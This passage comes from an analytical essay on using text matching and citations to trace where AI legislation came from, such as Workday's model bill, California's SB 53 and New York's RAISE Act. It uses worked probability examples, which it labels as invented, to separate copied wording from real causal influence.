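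The school study shows roughly which bodies official documents cite on AI, though only in education. No framework written specifically for AI appears in more than eight of the 36 documents. Companies such as Google, Microsoft and OpenAI account for 58 of the links between states and sources, the same number as international organisations such as UNESCO and the OECD. To measure how often national governments cite AI safety organisations, researchers would need to search full texts as well as reference lists for those organisations' names, former names and web addresses.

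The search also needs organisations' names in other languages. The OECD is the OCDE in French and Spanish, so a search for the English abbreviation would miss it. Sebastian Ramirez-Ruiz and Roman Senninger reported in 2026 that government policy documents across 185 countries largely cite sources from the Global North. This may reflect whose research governments trust, but any database that covers English documents better than others will exaggerate the pattern. Sampling mostly one party's committees would also change which organisations appear influential. Alexander Furnas and colleagues found that US congressional committees and think tanks aligned with different parties cite largely different research, with only 5 percent of the cited papers cited by both sides.

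Citation counts also include *ceremonial citations*, references that lend authority to a text without having shaped it. To identify them, a researcher must read the sentence around each citation. Phrases like "adapted from" or "modeled on" are good evidence of use, especially if the borrowed material appears in the source. A mention in a list of twenty other reports at the end of a document is very weak evidence of use.

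### From New York's law to California's expert report

The RAISE Act shows how text matching and citations can complement each other. New York's drafters left out the two SB 53 findings that mention California's expert working group or its report, so someone following only citations from New York's law would never reach the report. Text matching leads from the RAISE Act back to SB 53, whose findings lead to the report.

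SB 53 was an attempt to implement the report's recommendations. But its revenue test went against the report's advice on thresholds, so supporters and opponents of the bill could both cite the report.

The next step is to follow the report's references one claim at a time. A researcher who added its whole bibliography to the sources of SB 53 would count any paper cited in support of that advice as an influence on a law that did the opposite.

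## What a trace shows about influence

A source has influenced a law if the law, or the decision behind it, would have been different without that source. Copied sentences and citations are evidence only of what happened, so a researcher also has to work out what would have happened without the source. After matching hundreds of sections of the Affordable Care Act to earlier bills, Wilkerson and colleagues wrote that text reuse methods "cannot establish causality" and that their claims about influence in particular cases relied on assumptions and contextual evidence.

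Each of the four claims in the first section needs evidence that the claim before it does not. The bills that resemble Workday's template meet some of these demands:

| Claim | Evidence needed | The Workday bills |
|---|---|---|
| The texts are similar | Both texts, and an estimate of how often unrelated texts match as closely | Nine bills share at least ten sentences with the template |
| One descends from the other | Dated versions, and matches that chance, boilerplate or a common source would not produce | Likely in Connecticut, whose sponsor had the template; unclear for the three matching bills from 2023 |
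| A known person carried the wording | A dated message, a meeting record or a statement by someone involved | Connecticut's sponsor said Workday executives sent him the model bill |
| The source made a difference | Evidence of what legislators would have done without it | Unknown |

Dates can rule out a plausible explanation of how language got into a bill. The Record reported that a Workday executive presented the company's proposals to a multistate group of legislators on 1 March 2024. But by 15 February, legislators had already introduced all six bills The Record examined, so the presentation could have affected only later amendments.

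### Wording, existence and effects

A source can affect a provision's wording, whether the provision exists, or what people do because of it. Suppose a state would have regulated hiring software anyway, but copied Workday's line limiting the rules to tools that are the "controlling factor" in a decision. Workday would have influenced the law's wording but not its existence. That could still matter a great deal, because the line determines which employers have to comply. If the state would have passed no law without Workday, the company would also have influenced the law's existence.

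Advocacy can change a bill's wording without changing what companies do. Some of Anthropic's requests probably changed the wording of SB 1047, but Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, so no developer ever had to follow the new text. A law can also require what companies already do, in which case the source of its wording has changed little beyond the law itself.

Evidence from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) suggests that researchers should check whether the changes they count alter a rule's substance or only its wording. *Who Gets Heeded?* examined 116 legal obligations that each drew at least five commenters and that the agency then reworded or changed in substance. Organisations were the majority of commenters on 87 percent of the obligations that the agency only reworded, but on 57 percent of those it changed in substance. The difference is uncertain because the researchers inferred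 from the titles of comments whether an organisation had sent them, and they could not confirm the pattern within single rulemakings. They also had to correct the labels for the type of change by hand, because their text-similarity software often confused a rewording with a change in substance.

A law's passage can depend on more than one person. In the 1960s Senator Abraham Ribicoff proposed a motor vehicle safety bill that got nowhere in committee. The committee's chairman, Warren Magnuson, was looking for an issue to champion and put much of Ribicoff's language into his own bill, which became law in 1966. LegBranch's *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made*, a post by three political scientists, uses this case to show that a law's sponsor may not deserve all the credit. Magnuson might have chosen another issue without Ribicoff, whose bill would probably have died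 without Magnuson, so it makes no sense to divide the credit into percentages that add up to 100.

The opposite problem arises when several sources would each have been enough. The Record found that Microsoft and other technology companies were also offering legislators guidance. If Microsoft would have supplied a similar clause had Workday not, then Workday made no difference by the definition used here, even though its sentences are in the bill. The industry as a whole could still have made a difference. Researchers should specify whether a claim is about one company or all the companies that wanted the same thing.

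### Five other explanations for a match

Two texts may be similar because they share a source. The 2023 bills that match the Lawyers' Committee's template are a likely example, since the bills and the template probably both drew on the federal privacy bill of 2022. A researcher can test this by looking only at the places where the template and the privacy bill differ. A state bill that regulates "covered entities", as the privacy bill does, and never mentions the template's "deployers" probably came from the privacy bill. This test works only if the researcher has the common source, so it would miss an unpublished memo.

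Two drafters can also reach the same words or number independently. The compute threshold of 10^26 operations, for example, is a round number just above the largest models of 2023, so different drafters could have chosen it separately. To estimate how likely an independent match is, a researcher could describe the purpose of a clause to 20 legislative drafters who have not seen the source and ask each to write it. If none of them produced the matching phrase, the chance of an independent match would probably be below 15 percent, by the 3/n rule described earlier. If 12 of them did, the match would be very weak evidence of copying. A language model would be a poor substitute for the drafters because it may have been trained on the source. A simpler check is to search for the phrase in texts that predate the source.

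The borrowing may also have gone the other way. ALEC's AI template resembles Utah's 2024 law because ALEC based its template on the law. Comparing dated versions can test for this. If Utah's legislators changed a sentence between January and March 2024, and the changed sentence appears in ALEC's August template, then the template was based on the amended bill. For Congress, Wilkerson and colleagues similarly suggest studying only the text added to a bill after its introduction and looking for its source in other bills. The Affordable Care Act was easier to trace because the bill that became the law had been about mortgages, so its earlier text could not have been the source of other members' health proposals. Comparing dates doesn't help when members introduce identical companion bills at the same time, which Wilkerson and colleagues note sometimes happens.

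A legislator may have wanted the provision before any group proposed it. In February 2024 Workday said it was "pleased to have contributed" to Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's California bill on automated decisions. But she had already proposed a version of the bill in 2023, and LAist describes her as one of the first lawmakers in the country to try to put the AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles from the Biden White House, into state law. She would probably have introduced some bill on automated decisions without Workday's help. Lobbyists also have good reason to take their templates to legislators who already agree with them, so such cases should be common.

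The test is the legislator's record before the contact, including earlier bills, speeches and votes. Wilkerson and colleagues looked at this kind of record when they traced the nursing home provisions of the Affordable Care Act to a bill by Senator Charles Grassley, who had worked on the subject since chairing a Senate committee on ageing from 1997 to 2000. If a lobby group had sent him a draft in 2009, it could have claimed credit for some of the wording but hardly for the existence of the provisions. For Bauer-Kahan, the useful comparison is between the dates of the 2023 versions of her bill and of her first contacts with Workday. Any clause she had written before then did not come from Workday.

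Finally, officials may adopt a term because it makes them look important or up to date. The British government renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023, and "frontier" suggests leadership as well as danger. To test this explanation, a researcher can check whether anything else changed with the name, such as the budget, the staff or the kinds of model under study. British officials kept the word but replaced its definition within about two months, dropping the requirement that a frontier model be potentially dangerous. Keeping the word without its original meaning fits the prestige explanation. But officials may also have thought the new definition was easier to apply, and only internal messages about the name could settle the question.

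### How much copied wording adds

Suppose a provision in a new law resembles a group's template. Either the group was decisive, meaning the provision would not exist without it, or the legislator would have written a similar provision anyway and at most used the template to save time. The numbers below are invented.

Before comparing the texts, a researcher thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the group was decisive. If it was, there is a 50 percent chance that the legislator copied its wording. If it was not, there is a 40 percent chance, because copying a ready-made clause is convenient even for someone who already wanted the provision. The probability that the group was decisive, given that the wording matches, is:

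$$P(\text{decisive}\mid\text{copied})=\frac{0.2\times0.5}{0.2\times0.5+0.8\times0.4}=\frac{0.10}{0.42}\approx24\%$$

Out of 100 such provisions, the group would have been decisive in 20, and legislators would have copied its wording in 10 of those. They would also have copied it in 32 of the other 80. The group would therefore have been decisive in only 10 of the 42 provisions with copied wording. Finding the copied text raises the probability that the group was decisive from 20 to 24 percent, even though it may prove beyond doubt where the wording came from.

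The result depends mostly on how often legislators copy text for convenience. If they did so only 10 percent of the time, copied wording would raise the probability to 56 percent. Hansen and colleagues found that states with more professional legislatures copy less from each other. If the same is true of copying from interest groups, a copied clause in California is better evidence of influence than the same clause in New Hampshire, because California's staff could more easily have written their own.

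The next table starts from 24 percent and adds one more piece of evidence at a time. These chances are also invented.

| Additional evidence | Chance if decisive | Chance if not | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provision contains an error from the template | 15% | 10% | 32% |
| Legislators removed the clause, then restored it after the group objected | 20% | 4% | 61% |
| A dated email from the group attaches the clause | 60% | 50% | 27% |
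| A dated email from the legislator's office says it had planned nothing on the subject | 16% | 2% | 71% |
| A very similar state where the group was inactive has no such provision | 75% | 25% | 48% |
| A very similar state where the group was inactive passed the provision anyway | 25% | 75% | 9% |

A copied error, such as the stray "covered entity" in the Lawyers' Committee's template, is excellent evidence that one text derives from another. It is much weaker evidence of influence, because a legislator who had always wanted the provision could also paste it carelessly. It does raise the probability of influence a little, because it suggests that the drafters had no clause of their own.

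A clause that disappears and comes back is more informative because one version of the text lacks it. New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is close to this pattern. The governor's proposed text reportedly replaced it with California's wording, but the final act has the 72 hours that legislators wanted, so they very probably made the difference in that dispute.

The two emails show why a researcher should not stop at proving contact. An email with the clause attached shows who delivered the text and can settle which text came first. But groups send drafts to people who already agree with them, so the recipient's plans before the email arrived matter far more in judging influence.

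If the restored clause and the comparison state were unrelated pieces of evidence, finding both would raise the probability to about 82 percent. But such evidence is often related, and multiplying the two would count the same fact twice. For example, an email about restoring a clause is largely the same evidence as the restoration.

### Looking for cases without the source

The Workday reporting allows a rough version of the comparison between states. It describes the company's involvement in some of the states with matching bills, and its outreach in one state with no bill. By March 2024 the cases looked like this:

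| | Bill close to the template | No bill |
|---|---|---|
| Workday worked with or contacted legislators | California, Connecticut, Washington | Maryland |
| Workday says it did not lobby on AI | Illinois, Rhode Island | Not surveyed |

In October 2023, Workday's Chandler Morse told Maryland lawmakers that he had held "active" discussions in at least five state capitals. Maryland still had no bill when The Record published its article, so lobbying was not enough to produce one there. If Workday's denial is accurate, the bills in Illinois and Rhode Island suggest that lobbying was not necessary either. The template may still have been necessary, since legislators in those states could have copied its wording from a bill elsewhere.

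The table leaves out New York, which had a matching bill, because the article doesn't report whether Workday lobbied there. Its biggest weakness is the lower right-hand cell, because a reporter looking for copies finds states with copies, and nobody counted the states where Workday didn't lobby and no matching bill appeared. Workday also chose where to lobby, presumably picking states whose legislators were already interested in AI. A fair comparison would match each lobbied state with an unlobbied one that had similar politics and had shown the same interest in AI before the lobbying began.

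In the EPA study, such matching weakened the apparent evidence of influence. Across 12,243 proposed obligations, the agency revised 69.0 percent of those with five or more commenters and 51.5 percent of the others, an odds ratio of about 2.1. Some rules attract more comments and also change more, whatever the comments say. Among obligations in the same rulemaking, the odds ratio was 1.54, with a margin of error from 0.83 to 2.87, so the data are consistent with no relationship.

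Most of the revisions were to obligations that no commenter had addressed, so groups that got the changes they asked for would probably have gotten some of them without asking. Whether comments supported or opposed an obligation didn't help predict revisions either. The EPA revised 62.3 percent of the obligations that at least one commenter opposed and 68.3 percent of those that at least one supported, a difference that could easily be chance. If the EPA had simply counted opponents, it would have revised the opposed obligations more often.

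### Why missing text is weak evidence of no influence

In the same invented example, 58 of the 100 provisions contain no copied wording, and the group was decisive in 10 of those. Finding no match therefore lowers the probability of decisive influence only from 20 percent to 17 percent, so a researcher who finds none of a lobbyist's sentences in a law has learned very little about whether the lobbyist influenced it.

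Some of the most valuable lobbying stops a bill from passing, which leaves no law to search. Industry groups broadly opposed the 2023 version of Bauer-Kahan's bill, and it failed. If their opposition was the reason, they had a very large influence on California law that year, but a search of the state's statutes would find no trace of it. To detect this kind of influence, researchers have to start with failed bills and find out who opposed them.

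Deleted clauses are nearly as hard to see. Fortune (2024) reported that Workday endorsed California's bill after the removal of a provision that would have let citizens sue. Workday's own template gives workers no right to sue, so the deletion made the bill match the template on this point. Comparing drafts of the bill would reveal this change, but searching for shared sentences would not. Neither method would show whether legislators removed the provision to win Workday's support or for some other reason, because the order of events fits both explanations.

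Paraphrase also hides influence. California's SB 53 was an attempt to follow the advice of the state's expert working group, which it rewords in statutory language. The group could have had a decisive influence on the law without supplying any of its clauses. Sentence embeddings might match the law to the group's report, but they would also match it to every other report that gave similar advice.

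Personal contact may leave no trace. Washington's Clyde Shavers told The Record that he had spoken to a California legislator about their bills. We know about the conversation only because he mentioned it to a reporter, and of the other lawmakers the outlet contacted, only Maroney responded. Researchers can also ask officials who are lobbied. Tran and colleagues mention a survey of 115 former EPA regulators, who valued comments containing data and technical recommendations. Such surveys show what officials think persuades them, which may differ from what does.

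### When a law gives a group what it wanted

*Regulatory capture* is an industry's success in bending regulation to its own benefit. Many studies claim to have found it by showing that official decisions agree with what the industry wanted. Carpenter (2013), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, argues that few of these studies can show that the agreement is the result of capture, and he calls the field's standards of evidence "rather low". Officials might instead be representing voters who share the industry's view, or they might have good reasons to give weight to some feature of the firms. The public and the industry might also want the same thing.

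All three alternatives are plausible for AI laws. A legislator with many constituents who work for technology companies may be representing them. An official may reasonably defer to Anthropic on how long a training run takes, because the company knows. Interests can also coincide, as they may have on uniform state laws. Morse urged states to "harmonize" their AI bills, which would make compliance cheaper for Workday. Shavers also wanted legislatures to work together so that companies would not face conflicting rules. He might have taken the argument from Workday, but legislators wanted consistent state laws long before AI companies existed.

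Businesses may also want different things from the same law. Workday endorsed California's bill, but the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it because companies' assessments of their own systems might become public in litigation. Whether the bill looks like a win for business therefore depends on whether a researcher compares it with Workday's template or with the Chamber's position.

Provisions are most informative about influence when other explanations for them are weakest. If a clause helps one company, has no obvious public benefit, and goes against what the sponsor previously supported, the case for capture is much stronger than for a clause that many groups wanted. Even then, showing capture requires evidence of what the sponsor would have done otherwise.

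### Does tracing favour those who publish?

The best argument for studying text is that the alternatives, such as official sponsorship, are worse guides to where a law came from. Casas, Denny and Wilkerson report on LegBranch that about half of the bills that become law in Congress are enacted as parts of other bills. Counting these doubles the number of members who have sponsored at least one successful bill, and the additional members are more likely to belong to the minority party. This matters for AI because Congress has put most of its AI laws into defence authorisation acts, which the leaders of the relevant committees sponsor by convention. Text is also public, so anyone who doubts a match can read both passages.

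But these successes are mostly about legislators, whose bills are all public. Lobbyists' drafts are usually private, so the method is weakest at tracing lobbyists' influence, which is what people most often want to use it for. It can show which member of Congress first proposed a clause and still miss the company that wrote it.

Critics can go further and argue that tracing rewards organisations for publishing templates. If a group posts a model bill, every later resemblance can add to its score, while a group that gets the same clause into law with a telephone call scores nothing. A long template full of common definitions would score especially highly. If funders judged advocates by these scores, advocates would write more templates, whether or not templates changed any laws.

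Supporters of tracing can reasonably point out that confidential drafts sometimes become available. Workday marked its template confidential, but researchers could search for it once a reporter had obtained a copy. Tracing can also show that a publisher deserves less credit, as with ALEC in Utah, where the dates show that the law came first. These points support using text to establish where wording came from, but not to rank organisations by influence, because the ranking would omit organisations with hidden drafts, and nobody knows how many there are.

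### What a sound report should state

A reader needs five pieces of information to judge a claim about text reuse. The third column applies them to Pham and colleagues' search for Workday's template.

| Item | What to state | The Workday search |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Documents, dates, versions and exclusions | 1,804 bills from January 2023 to mid-April 2025, in their latest versions, with long bills trimmed |
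| Threshold | The rule for a match, and the results just below it | At least ten closely matching sentences; Connecticut fell short |
| Error rates | Precision and recall on a hand-labelled sample of the same kind of text | Connecticut is a probable miss, so recall is below 100 percent |
| Rival explanations | Which ones the researcher tested, and which remain open | Direction is unclear for three bills; legislators may have copied each other |
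| Claim | Which of the four claims the evidence supports | Similarity for nine bills; no claim that Workday made the difference |

A study should describe what its corpus probably lacks as well as what it contains. The Center for Tech Responsibility at Brown names selection bias as a key limitation of its own study, because the bills in it do not fully represent the range of AI legislation. Studies should be equally open about their error rates, and *Who Gets Heeded?* is a good model. Its method diagram marks which steps the researchers audited against human readers. They report that extracting legal obligations was 95 percent precise on a sample of 66 and that matching comments to obligations also agreed well with human judgment, but that classifying changes by text similarity failed its audit.

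Researchers should also publish the matched passages where they can. Suresh and colleagues designed their method to let users read the speeches and lobby papers behind each link. They did not publish links to individual members, and researchers should be just as careful, checking a match by hand before naming a state legislator whose bill resembles a company's template.

The wording of a headline should match the evidence. "Resembles" needs only the two texts, "derives from" needs dates and the elimination of other explanations, "brought" needs evidence of who carried the text, and "because of" needs evidence of what would have happened otherwise. The union list of "Workday Bills" described earlier (CWA, 2026) claims more than its evidence supports. It describes a template that Workday "shopped to multiple states" and bills in at least 11 states, including Illinois and Rhode Island, where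 the company denies lobbying. The list's source is a presentation by the Center for Democracy and Technology, whose lawyer had criticised the template in the press. The bills may all resemble the template, but calling them Workday's bills implies that the company was behind each one.
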